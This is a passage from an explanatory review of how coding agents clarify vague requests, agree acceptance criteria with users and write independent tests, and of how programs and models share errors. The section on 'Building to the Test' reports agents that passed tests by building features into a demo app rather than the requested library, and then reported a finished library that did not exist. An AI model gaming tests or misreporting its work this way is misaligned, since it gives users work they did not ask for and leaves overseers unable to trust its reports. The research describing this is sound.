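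On average, GPT-5-Coder cleared up a condition after 1.5 turns of conversation, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4. These averages cover only the conditions an agent eventually cleared up, so an agent that gave up on the hard ones could look efficient. Agents that asked good first questions weren't necessarily good at following up, as the correlation between the two skills was only 0.32. Li and colleagues also report that most agents struggled with vague terms, the category that "inactive" belongs to.

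ClarEval measures what agents ask when the test calls for questions. It provides little evidence of whether they would stop to ask during an ordinary job, and Ji and colleagues' results suggest that many would not.

### Reasons to ask less

The five minutes in the decision rule can be too low an estimate, because the manager also has to stop other work and remember what the job was about. If one manager supervises ten agents and each asks three such questions a day, answering them takes two and a half hours even without the interruptions. Frequent questions may also lower the quality of the answers. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more prompts, and a manager who has answered 20 trivial questions may not think hard about the one that matters. In the rule, each extra question can raise c and lower r for the next.

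Many questions also fail because the user can't answer them. Even with Clariti, only 37% of questions asked for missing information that the full description contained. The rest asked for something the description didn't include or the agent already had. A real user might know more or less than the description contains, but an agent shouldn't assume that every question will get a useful reply.

The user may also not yet know what the job requires. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been worked out from the project itself.

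In the main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, so the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The payment logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this. If the agent asked, "Should I retry every payment that times out?", the user might well say yes, giving the agent explicit approval for the wrong behavior. The agent needs to read the logs before asking. It can then ask a better question, or realize that it doesn't need to ask, since nobody wants to charge customers twice.

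TiGanEval is a set of 64 tasks in which a simulated user understands only part of what the job requires. Each task has five requirements, and the first instruction covers at most two of them. The agent can discover the rest from code, records or experiments, or by asking the user. Eight leading models had completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they were given the full requirements. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence rather than as the complete specification raised their scores by 16 to 34 points compared with following it literally, but the scores were still well below those with full requirements. Most failures occurred because the agents never opened the evidence or didn't use it.

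TiGanEval is unusual in giving its simulated user an incomplete understanding. In *Asking What Matters*, the user is a copy of GPT-5 with the full description. ClarEval uses a script written from the right answers, and the simulated user in Gulati and colleagues' 300 sessions always supplies exactly what is missing. *AM-BENCH* makes a similar assumption in its estimates. These last four probably overstate how much asking real people would help, since people forget things, misunderstand the question or haven't decided. They do show that agents can make good use of a complete answer.

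A user who can't supply a definition can often still judge an example. The marketing manager may have no rule for inactivity, but could probably say straight away that the coat buyer should stay on the list and that someone who has neither visited nor bought anything for two years should go. Neither answer gives a number of months, so the agent would need to ask about a few more borderline customers, or propose a cutoff and show which customers it would remove.

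## Agreeing acceptance criteria with the user before work starts

If the agent records the manager's answer about the coat buyer before writing the script, it has a test whose expected result came from the manager. An acceptance criterion can be a single case like this one or a general rule.

Criteria that an agent writes by itself may look just as good as agreed ones. "The script removes every customer with no login for 90 days and keeps everyone else" is precise and easy to test, but it only restates the agent's reading of the task as a requirement.

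### Finding cases that separate the readings

The cases worth asking about are those where plausible readings of the request give different results. Suppose the agent finds that the shop also takes orders by telephone and keeps them in a separate file. "Inactive" now has at least three possible meanings:

| Customer | No login for 90 days | No online purchase for 12 months | No purchase of any kind for 12 months |
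|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a coat online six months ago, no login since | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Browses every week, last bought anything two years ago | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Orders by telephone every month, has never logged in | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| No login or purchase for two years | Remove | Remove | Remove |

If the manager wants the telephone customer to stay, only the third reading fits. If not, asking about the coat buyer will show which of the other two is right. Asking about the customer in the last row doesn't help, because every reading gives the same result.

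If the agent asked only about the first two customers, the manager's answers would rule out the interpretation based on logins but wouldn't show whether shop purchases count as well as online orders. The agent might then check only online orders and delete a customer who buys from the shop every month.

An agent could turn this into a routine:

1. List the plausible meanings of each vague word in the request.
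2. Apply each meaning to the real records in a trial run, and group the records by the results they get.
3. Set aside the groups on which every meaning agrees.
4. Show the user one record from each remaining group and ask for the right result, accepting "I don't know" as an answer.
5. Save the answers as tests, with the user's reasons.
6. Propose a rule that fits the answers, and ask the user to approve it along with the cases.

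The last step matters because a few cases rarely determine a whole rule. If the manager keeps the coat buyer and removes the person who only browses, any cutoff between six months and two years would fit both decisions.

Once the manager has approved the criteria, the agent can change its script to meet them, but only the manager can change the criteria. This prevents the agent from "correcting" a test that conflicts with its own reading, as described earlier. The expected results also can't come from faulty code, because they are agreed before any code exists.

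Like clarifying questions, the routine can miss a reading the agent never thinks of, so the agent should look for unusual records as well as alternative meanings. A customer with a blank login date is worth asking about, even if the agent has no idea why the date is blank.

### Choosing the test to ask about

For small programs, software can do much of this automatically. Lahiri and his co-authors introduced a system called TiCoder in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried it with real programmers. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests from the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program, then asks the user about the test with the highest score:

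score = min(programs that pass, programs that fail) / max(programs that pass, programs that fail)

A test that 50 programs pass and 50 fail scores 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of them. A test that 90 pass and 10 fail scores 0.11, and one that every program passes scores 0. If every question split the remaining programs in half, seven questions would reduce 100 programs to one.

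In one example, a user wants a function that checks whether a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The intended function allows only two sequences, but some of the model's programs also accept "aa_bb_cc". TiCoder asks the user whether the function should return true for that string. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that returns true for it. If the user says the result is undefined, TiCoder discards nothing.

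#### The user study

Fifteen programmers each did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five that a model had written. One assistant showed all five. The other two first asked the participant about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

| What the assistant asked | Correct judgments | Mental workload (0–100) | Average time |
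|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 45 | 328 s |
| Whether a proposed result is right | 84% | 28 | 284 s |
| What the result should be | 64% | 30 | 254 s |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% wasn't. Both versions reduced mental workload significantly, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

The study had only 15 participants, and its design favored the method. Fakhoury and colleagues had chosen tests that each eliminated one or two wrong programs, so the study shows that good questions help, but not that TiCoder will always find them. The participants also worked from the researchers' descriptions rather than their own half-formed wishes. Lahiri later described all 15 as professional developers, although the original paper lists nine as working in academia.

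Participants seemed to find it harder to supply a result than to judge one. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 proposed agreed with it, but when the assistant left the result blank, half answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a proposed 3, so this isn't a clear argument for proposing results. For the mailing list, the agent can avoid both problems by asking, "Should this customer stay or go?"

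#### The cost of a wrong answer

A wrong answer from the user can do more harm than no answer. TiCoder discards every program that conflicts with the user's answer, so one mistake eliminates all the correct programs. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in five questions is about 23%. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question. To guard against a wrong answer, the mailing-list agent could also ask about a second telephone customer, or ask the manager whether the rule it proposes at the end sounds right.

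To test TiCoder on hundreds of problems, the researchers used the benchmark's reference solution in place of the user, so the answers to TiCoder's questions were always correct. On the MBPP problems, GPT-4-32k's first choice of program was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after the first and best-chosen question, and 84% after five.

These figures are an upper limit for real users. The abstract also reports an average gain of 46 percentage points after five questions, but the paper's results for seven models average only about 34 points, even when the simulated user supplies the right output.

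Agreed test cases can be more useful for filtering the work than as extra instructions. GPT-4-32k solved 80.9% of the MBPP problems with all of a problem's tests in its prompt, slightly fewer than TiCoder solved after a single question. However, TiCoder had up to 100 programs to choose from, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

### From single cases to rules

TiCoder's tests are the simplest form of what Lahiri calls intent formalization, which means translating what a user informally wants into conditions that a computer can check. Stronger forms cover more situations. For the mailing list, they might look like this:

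| Form | Example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The coat buyer stays on the list. | One customer |
| Code contract, which the program checks as it runs | Stop if anyone about to be removed bought something in the last 12 months. | Every customer, each time the script runs |
| Logical contract, which another program tries to prove | The script never removes a recent buyer from any possible list. | Every possible list |
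| Domain-specific language | A complete rule from which a tool generates the script. | The whole behavior of the script |

Lahiri cites some evidence that models can write these stronger forms. On a benchmark of hundreds of real bugs in Java projects, conditions that models wrote from descriptions caught one in eight. A system called 3DGen turned the published standards for 20 network formats into programs with proofs of correctness, but those standards are long technical documents, much more detailed than the manager's one sentence.

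Checking a condition more rigorously doesn't make the condition more likely to be right. Even a valid proof that the script never removes anyone who logged in recently would prove the wrong rule.

The agreed cases can help to check a proposed rule before any script exists. Lahiri describes a method with two steps. The rule should accept the right outcome in every agreed case, and it should reject the case if somebody changes the outcome to a wrong one. Suppose the manager has decided to keep the coat buyer and the telephone customer and to remove the person who only browses, and the agent proposes this rule:

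"Never remove anyone who has bought something in the last 12 months."

The rule accepts all three correct decisions and rejects two of the three wrong ones, which are removing the coat buyer and removing the telephone customer. It still accepts keeping the person who only browses, so a script that removed nobody would satisfy it. Adding "and remove everyone else" catches all three wrong outcomes. Lahiri calls accepting right outcomes soundness and rejecting wrong ones completeness, which is the reverse of how Barr and colleagues use those words for oracles.

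This check can't find a mistake in the cases themselves, and Lahiri lists validating specifications among seven open problems. Another is deciding what to clarify. TiCoder finds its questions by comparing many complete programs, which takes a lot of computation when each program is large. A third is that most programming changes existing code, so the criteria also have to cover what should stay the same.

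### The Verification Contract

Sion and April propose a Verification Contract, a document that records what the user and agent have settled. It states what somebody must demonstrate before the user accepts the system, whereas a specification describes what the system must do. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees, which are claims that a test could prove false, and the evidence needed for them.

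In one example contract, users of a document service may read only documents they own. One of its guarantees is that no user's request returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a search or an export. The evidence it requires includes tests over sequences of requests. The contract also lists an open question: "may an administrator read all documents?"

An agent may draft the contract, but a person approves it before any implementation exists. If the specification leaves something unclear, the draft should list it as an open question instead of quietly choosing an answer. A contract for the mailing list could be short:

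- **Guarantees:** Nobody who bought anything online or by telephone in the last 12 months leaves the list. Everyone else does.
- **Required evidence:** A comparison of the removed names with both sets of orders, and the right result for each agreed customer.
- **Open question:** Should someone who joined yesterday and hasn't bought anything yet stay?

The open question shows the manager that the second guarantee, taken literally, would remove yesterday's new customer.

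Sion and April argue that people can review a contract more easily than code, because a contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks rather than on the size of the program. This is plausible, but they did not test it. In their study, the agents that wrote independent tests received the specification directly, and nobody produced or approved a contract.

The study offers some evidence that agents can find open questions. An agent in a fresh session, given the specification but not the code, reported at least one in 91% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in one specification. In most runs, the agent noticed two of them: whether letter case should matter outside the basic Latin alphabet, and whether an empty payment key was valid. It never asked about administrators, the question in Sion and April's example. A list of open questions may therefore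 be incomplete even after the user approves it.

### What a correct specification adds

In their experiment with incomplete tickets, Haeri and Ghelichi also measured how often the code was correct after testing and repair. The same model wrote the same number of tests for each function, either from the ticket plus instructions to cover edge cases or from the ticket plus the full list of rules. They then checked the repaired code with hidden tests.

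The share of functions that ended up correct rose from 62% with the ticket alone to 100% with the rules, a gain of 38 percentage points. The gain was the same whether Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 wrote the code, even though the tester without the rules got two rounds of repair instead of one. It was smaller with models from other companies, at 28 points for GPT-5.3-codex and 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

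To find out which part of the list mattered, Haeri and Ghelichi gave the tester different instructions for 30 buggy functions:

| What the tester had | Bugs caught |
|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 of 30 |
| The ticket, with instructions to plan the cases first | 2 of 30 |
| The ticket, with instructions to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The ticket and the rules in a plain paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The ticket and a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

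Almost all the benefit came from the content of the rules, so a user can describe what they want in ordinary sentences. Putting the rules in a list helped a little because it made the tester deal with every rule. When the rules were in a paragraph, the tester missed three bugs, all in a function for splitting money. The tester had the relevant rule but didn't write a test that would expose the bug.

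The rules also prevented false alarms. On three functions with less obvious behavior, tests written from the ticket rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did.

The rules made no difference on tasks where the difficulty was in the algorithm. Haeri and Ghelichi found no bugs in 45 programs for eight such tasks, so the tests had nothing to catch. They then tried 24 clearly described problems from HumanEval+. Only 22 of 360 programs were wrong, and the tester caught 13 of them with the rules and 14 without. Agreeing criteria is therefore unlikely to help much when the request already specifies what counts as correct.

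#### Why the rules had to be right

The main experiment used correct specifications written by people. The tickets deliberately left out rules that the hidden tests checked, so one tester had essential information that the other lacked. The 38 points measure the value of getting that information from somebody who has it. They don't show that an agent would gain as much from criteria it wrote alone, and Haeri and Ghelichi's own results suggest it wouldn't. As described earlier, rules that a model derived from the tickets led to tests that caught less than half as many bugs.

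The model that wrote the code also never received the full rules in the main comparison, so the user might have done just as well by putting them in the original request.

Users may not need to write all the rules themselves. The eight main tasks had 38 rules, and Haeri and Ghelichi estimate that a person would have needed to add or correct only five after the model drafted them. The person would still have to know which five. One way to find them is to ask the user about cases where plausible readings disagree, so that the user doesn't have to check the whole list for gaps.

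If the user has time for only a few questions, the agent should ask about unusual situations first. When the tester had just one rule per function, it caught 70% of the bugs if the rule described an error or invalid input, and none if the rule described normal behavior. For the mailing list, asking about the telephone customer is more useful than confirming that someone who bought something yesterday should stay on it.

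### Wrong and missing criteria

Haeri and Ghelichi also deliberately damaged their specifications. When they removed the rules about invalid inputs, the number of bugs caught fell from 30 to 6. The remaining tests all expected the right results. The paper argues that neither missing nor wrong rules fail silently, but this seems too optimistic about missing ones. A user would see every test pass, with no sign that a rule was missing.

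With a wrong rule added to an otherwise correct list, the tests still caught all 30 bugs, but 15 of the 87 tests expected the wrong result. The effect could be worse if a wrong rule replaced the right one, because no test would then contradict it. This could happen if the manager approved the login rule after only skimming it. Later reviewers might then treat the mistake as the manager's decision.

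Having the right criteria doesn't ensure the agent will meet them. In *FeatureArc*, 45% of stages failed even though the agent's checks had covered every acceptance criterion.

### Meeting the criteria but missing the request

Users rarely write down everything that matters, and an agent working toward the acceptance criteria may neglect the rest. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied a case where the request did state the neglected part. They asked two coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table from one web framework in another, as a reusable library of components that other programmers could put in their own applications.

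The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behavior. In some runs, the agents could run these tests as they worked and see which failed, but couldn't read the test code. Because a library does nothing until an application uses it, the tests ran on a small demo app that each agent also had to provide.

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those runs, the demonstration app contained its own code for at least one of four main features, such as sorting or selecting rows, and the library's version of that feature was either unused or missing.

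| Agent | No access to the tests | Tests available, with a warning that they weren't the goal | Tests available, with looser instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |

The table counts runs in which at least one feature bypassed the library. The one GPT-5.5 run that kept to the library after the warning never used the tests and passed only 161 of them. The looser instructions differed in several ways, so the results don't show how much the warning itself helped.

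Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by replacing parts of each library with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed because the app had never used the library to resize columns. In a Claude run with a working library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The agents' final reports didn't reveal any of this. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported a completed reimplementation with reusable parts and 222 passing tests, but it had put everything in a single 1,758-line file and had no library. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the agents knowingly took a shortcut or failed to see what was missing. The request was clearly for a library, so the problem wasn't an ambiguous instruction.

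Eighteen runs on one task can't show how common this is, but they do show that an agent can score almost perfectly on honest tests and still fail to deliver what the user asked for. Even so, the agents got far more of the table's behavior right with the tests than without them.

One remedy is to add a criterion that tests the result the way the user will use it. Here, a separate application that used only the library could have run the same tests. Suppose the marketing manager wants a script to use every month. An agent could correct this month's list by hand and still deliver a script that doesn't work. Checking only this month's names would miss the problem, but running the script on last month's list would expose it.

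#### Criteria that record the wrong thing

Acceptance criteria can also turn a detail of how a behavior was measured into a requirement. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that records how an existing application behaves and uses the record as the specification for rebuilding it. In two applications, tests captured how the tool had measured a behavior rather than what should be true, and an agent that followed those tests built the measurement detail into the new version.

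The same thing could happen with the mailing list. On Monday, the agent counts 850 customers who should stay on the list and records "850 names remain" as a criterion. If 20 people join and buy something by Thursday, the right list has 870 names. An agent that treats 850 as a requirement would have to delete 20 customers who should stay. The criterion should state the rule for who stays and give 850 as Monday's count.

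Criteria can also miss things that their format can't express. Fawcett notes that tests which read a page's text or compare single screenshots can't represent animation. A rebuilt application could lose every animation and still pass.

Two cases are too few to show how often tests mislead agents in this way. Fawcett has also marked the report as superseded and corrected several of its claims. For instance, a program meant to enforce one of the tool's rules had crashed every time it ran. The list of corrections doesn't include the two cases.

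It does mention a run in which an agent using GPT-6 Astra stopped because the recorded specification and a test conflicted over an item's identifier. Stopping was sensible because the agent could not tell which reflected what the user wanted. If the mailing-list agent finds that an agreed case contradicts the agreed rule, it should likewise show both to the manager before changing either.

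## Separating the checks from the work

The manager can decide the expected results for a handful of cases but won't write all of them, so someone else has to supply the rest. The mailing-list agent could write them before it starts on the script, or leave them to a fresh session, another model or a colleague. Each option removes some of the ways one mistake can affect both the work and its check.

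### Who writes the checks

| Who writes the checks | Source of shared error it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, before it does the work | Copying from faulty code | The agent's reading |
| A fresh session of the same model, with only the request | The agent's plan, notes and code | The model's usual reading, and gaps in the request |
| A different model, with only the request | Tendencies peculiar to one model | Tendencies that models share, and gaps in the request |
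| A person other than the user | Tendencies that models share | Mistakes that people commonly make, and gaps in the request |
| The user | Gaps in the request | Slips, and points the user hasn't decided |

Writing the tests first keeps the agent from copying expected results out of its own faulty code. In the experiment described earlier, tests caught about 14% of faults when the code was in the session and 25% when the model saw only the task description. But the 25% came from new sessions, and an agent that has already planned to use logins will write login tests even if it writes them before the script.

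A fresh session contains none of the agent's plans or notes unless someone adds them. If the agent tells the checker to "test that the script removes everyone with no login for 90 days", it passes on its misreading in the instructions. Sion and April point out that a second agent can also pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, explanations or tests. The checker should therefore get the manager's own words, including any later answers. Without those answers, the checker will know less about the job than the agent does.

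A new reader can catch a misreading that the request contradicts. But if the manager wrote only "inactive", the new reader also has to guess what it means, and may well make the same guess. If a model judges inactivity by logins in 19 of every 20 sessions, then when an agent has used logins, a new session of the same model will disagree only about once in 20 jobs.

A different model may read the task differently by default, although models from different companies share many mistakes. How much a colleague can help depends on what they know. Someone in marketing may remember that the shop's reports have always counted purchases, while a freelance programmer has only the same ambiguous word to go on. The agent should ask whoever it consults what should happen to the coat buyer before showing its own answer, since people may accept a plausible answer without thinking.

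Only the user can say what they meant. The manager's time is limited, so it makes sense to spend it on the customers that the other checkers disagree about.

Independence also depends on who runs the check. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, and Sion and April adapt all three to agents. The verifier shouldn't share the builder's session (technical), the builder shouldn't start, configure or stop the verifier (managerial), and nobody should reward the verifier for the builder's success (financial). The managerial condition is easy to overlook. If the mailing-list agent runs its own checker and the checker requires recent buyers to stay on the list, the agent may conclude in good faith that the checker is broken and start another one.

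### What a fresh verifier caught

Sion and April tested some of these arrangements in a preregistered study, fixing their main hypotheses and methods before the main runs. The study used the three small services mentioned earlier, with 46 planted faults. They wrote the service for documents and payments, which had 14 of the faults. Two models that they weren't testing wrote the others, a room-booking service with 17 faults and an equipment-loan service with 15. Each fault was a single change to a correct reference program, chosen so that the program still passed the few visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

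Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The fullest form of independent checking then went like this:

1. A fresh session of the same model reads the specification, without the program, and writes tests.
2. The researchers freeze those tests.
3. The verifier reads the program and adds more tests, but can't change the frozen ones.
4. It sees up to six slightly altered copies of the program that its tests failed to catch, and can add tests for them.
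5. The builder receives a description of each failure, without the test code, and either repairs the program or rejects the complaint as contrary to the specification.

The last step could repeat up to three times. Withholding the test code makes it harder for the builder to fit the program to the tests.

| Who wrote the tests | What the writer saw | Planted faults caught | Tests that wrongly failed the reference program |
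|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Its whole session | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Fresh session, same model | The specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Fresh session, same model | The specification and the program | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Fresh session, same model | The specification, then the program | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| Another provider's model | The specification, then the program | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The full verifier caught 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. The difference was statistically significant but varied by service. On the loan service, the builder's tests and all the same-model verifiers caught the same 14 faults in every run. On the documents service, the builder's tests had ten chances to catch the payment-key fault described earlier and a similar one, and missed every time. The full verifier caught them six times out of ten.

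The other provider's model, GPT-5.5, did worse than the full same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. This is weak evidence against using a different model, because the study compared only one pair. GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this kind of testing, which could have hidden any benefit from its independence.

A verifier that could see the program caught more faults than one that had only the specification, although other models had written worse tests in experiments that showed them code. The results probably differ because the code in those experiments was faulty, while every program in this study was correct, so any expected results the verifier copied from the program would have been right.

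The builder in this study never produced wrong work, so there was no misreading for its tests to repeat. The gain from 85.1% to 95.4% therefore shows that a fresh verifier covers more behavior, but not that it can correct a misreading.

The study does show that a new reader can expose an ambiguity. Same-model verifiers that started from the specification alone raised the two open questions mentioned earlier, asking about letter case in seven of ten runs and about empty payment keys in eight. The builder never raised either question. The verifier that received the program along with the specification didn't either, perhaps because a working program already implements an answer to each. GPT-5.5 never raised them, even though it also read the specification first.

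This evidence is more encouraging for the mailing list than the detection rates are, because a checker that reads the request before any script exists might ask what "inactive" means. But the evidence comes from five runs per arrangement on one service.

### When the check is wrong

An independent check can also reject good work. Sion and April used each set of tests as a release gate, which blocked a program if any test failed. All 15 programs were correct, but the full verifier blocked 14 of them. The builder's own tests blocked none.

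Of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid, 282 failed because the researchers' test harness, the program that runs the tests, couldn't supply the inputs they needed. Those tests failed on every program, including the reference. When Sion and April rescored the results with those tests running properly, the full verifier still blocked eight correct programs, and GPT-5.5 blocked none. Fewer than 1% of the full verifier's tests were actually wrong, but one failing test is enough to block a release.

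Many of the wrong tests required something the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters the system can't encode. In the mailing-list job, a checker might similarly require that yesterday's new customer stay on the list, although the manager has never said so.

None of the false alarms made a program worse, because the builder could reject them. In one run, the builder correctly explained that the tests were failing because of how the harness called them, which led the researchers to the defect.

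A builder that has misread the task could misuse the same freedom. The mailing-list agent might reject a correct test for the coat buyer, just as it might wrongly change the shop's old test. Sion and April recommend reporting which tests the builder disputes, and why, so that a person can decide. The manager could settle that dispute in a few seconds, but only if the agent reports it.

### People who worked apart and made the same mistakes

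In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes. The standard argument that this method achieves very high reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

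Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time.

However, the programs often failed on the same inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs, a figure worked out backward from the paper's test statistic.

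Many of the shared mistakes were reasonable. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so habits particular to one university can't explain them. Knight and Leveson also didn't think the specification caused the mistakes, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

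A tester who works out expected results from a request is doing much the same job as a second programmer. Knight and Leveson similarly argue in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that people who write test data are likely to make the same errors as the programmers.

#### The dispute

The criticisms came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that the problem was too small, that the programmers had worked too casually and that the programs hadn't been tested enough. They also said that their own experiment at UCLA had found few identical faults.

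Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical faults doesn't settle the matter, because programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers hadn't tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Knight and Leveson also thought the UCLA specification was so detailed that the programs had little room to differ.

The best evidence Knight and Leveson cite is a replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. They say it reached the same conclusion as theirs and had one of the critics on its team. Butler and Finelli also called the independence assumption problematic in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment could justify it at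 the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

The critics were right that one small problem can't provide a general rate, and Knight and Leveson had said so in the original paper. They also hadn't claimed that extra versions were useless. On average, their programs failed about once in 1,400 inputs, while a majority vote of three failed about once in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed roughly once in a million inputs, based on the published failure counts.

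### Models that make the same mistakes

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They used the original specification and combined 23 models with three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million new inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

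The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. Some rules depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the model or the language often made no difference. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

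A smaller group of failures came from a clause about angles that programmers could implement with either of two calculations. These are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers on a computer in borderline cases. The text alone didn't settle which to use, so the angle clause is closer to "inactive", whereas the geometry mistake is a failure to carry out a clear instruction.

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming is still useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes of three. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting was very good at overruling that program. But in nearly a third of the groups of three, the majority still failed, on about 416 inputs on average and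 never on more than 419, probably because at least two programs in each of those groups had the same geometry mistake.

#### Different models, languages and prompts

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, looked at many more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. To judge whether two programs failed together more often than chance would predict, the researchers calculated

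expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ / T

where F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of tests that the two programs fail and T is the total number of tests. If each program fails 6 of 30 tests, they should share about 1.2 failures by chance. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more than this formula predicts, and the overlap was greater still on edge cases. Some of the excess may arise because certain tests are harder for everyone, but a user who relies on a second program is no better off for that.

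A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt style made little difference. So a different model seems to add something that another session of the same model doesn't, although GPT-5.5 added nothing in the study by Sion and April.

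The extra model also has to be good enough. The most reliable pair of models that Nogueira and colleagues tested scored 0.97, while the better model in that pair scored 0.98 alone. The models tested were mostly smaller or older. Because the problems had precise specifications with one right answer, vague requests can't explain the shared failures. Vague requests give models a further reason to make the same guess.

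#### Evidence from other kinds of work

The pattern also appears outside code. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but was often outvoted.

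*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, taken from separate research. Some correlation is expected in either group, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong at once. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a person's check may be more independent than another model's.

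Researchers disagree about whether better models will help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Both could be right, because the first study measured whether models chose the same wrong answer and the second measured whether they failed the same test. Neither measured how often two models misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

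### Choosing by agreement

Some systems treat agreement between programs and tests as a sign that both are right. An early example was CodeT, from 2022, which generated many programs and many tests and looked for large groups that agreed. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, use the same idea to filter tests when no correct program is available. Their system, ConVerTest, works as follows:

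1. The model outlines several tests, each with a situation but no expected result.
2. It completes each outline several times, and the system keeps the most common version.
3. Separately, the model writes several programs, questioning and revising each one.
4. The system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It scores each group and takes a program from the best one as its reference.
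6. It discards every test that the reference program fails.

The score is

score = tests passed × √(programs in the group)

Suppose the model writes ten scripts for the mailing list, eight using logins and two using purchases. It also writes 12 tests, of which two involve customers for whom both rules give the same result, eight expect the login rule's result, and two expect the purchase rule's result.

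| Group | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 scripts that use logins | 10 | 10 × √8 ≈ 28.3 |
| 2 scripts that use purchases | 4 | 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 |

The system chooses a login script and discards the two purchase tests, the only ones that could have exposed the misreading. If every script and test had used logins, a single group would have passed everything and earned the highest possible score. The formula compares programs and tests only with each other, so it can't detect an error that they share.

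ConVerTest can detect errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which are common. Before the final filter, 51% to 77% of the tests were valid, depending on the model and the benchmark. Of the tests that ConVerTest kept, 84% to 91% were valid, and it discarded few valid ones.

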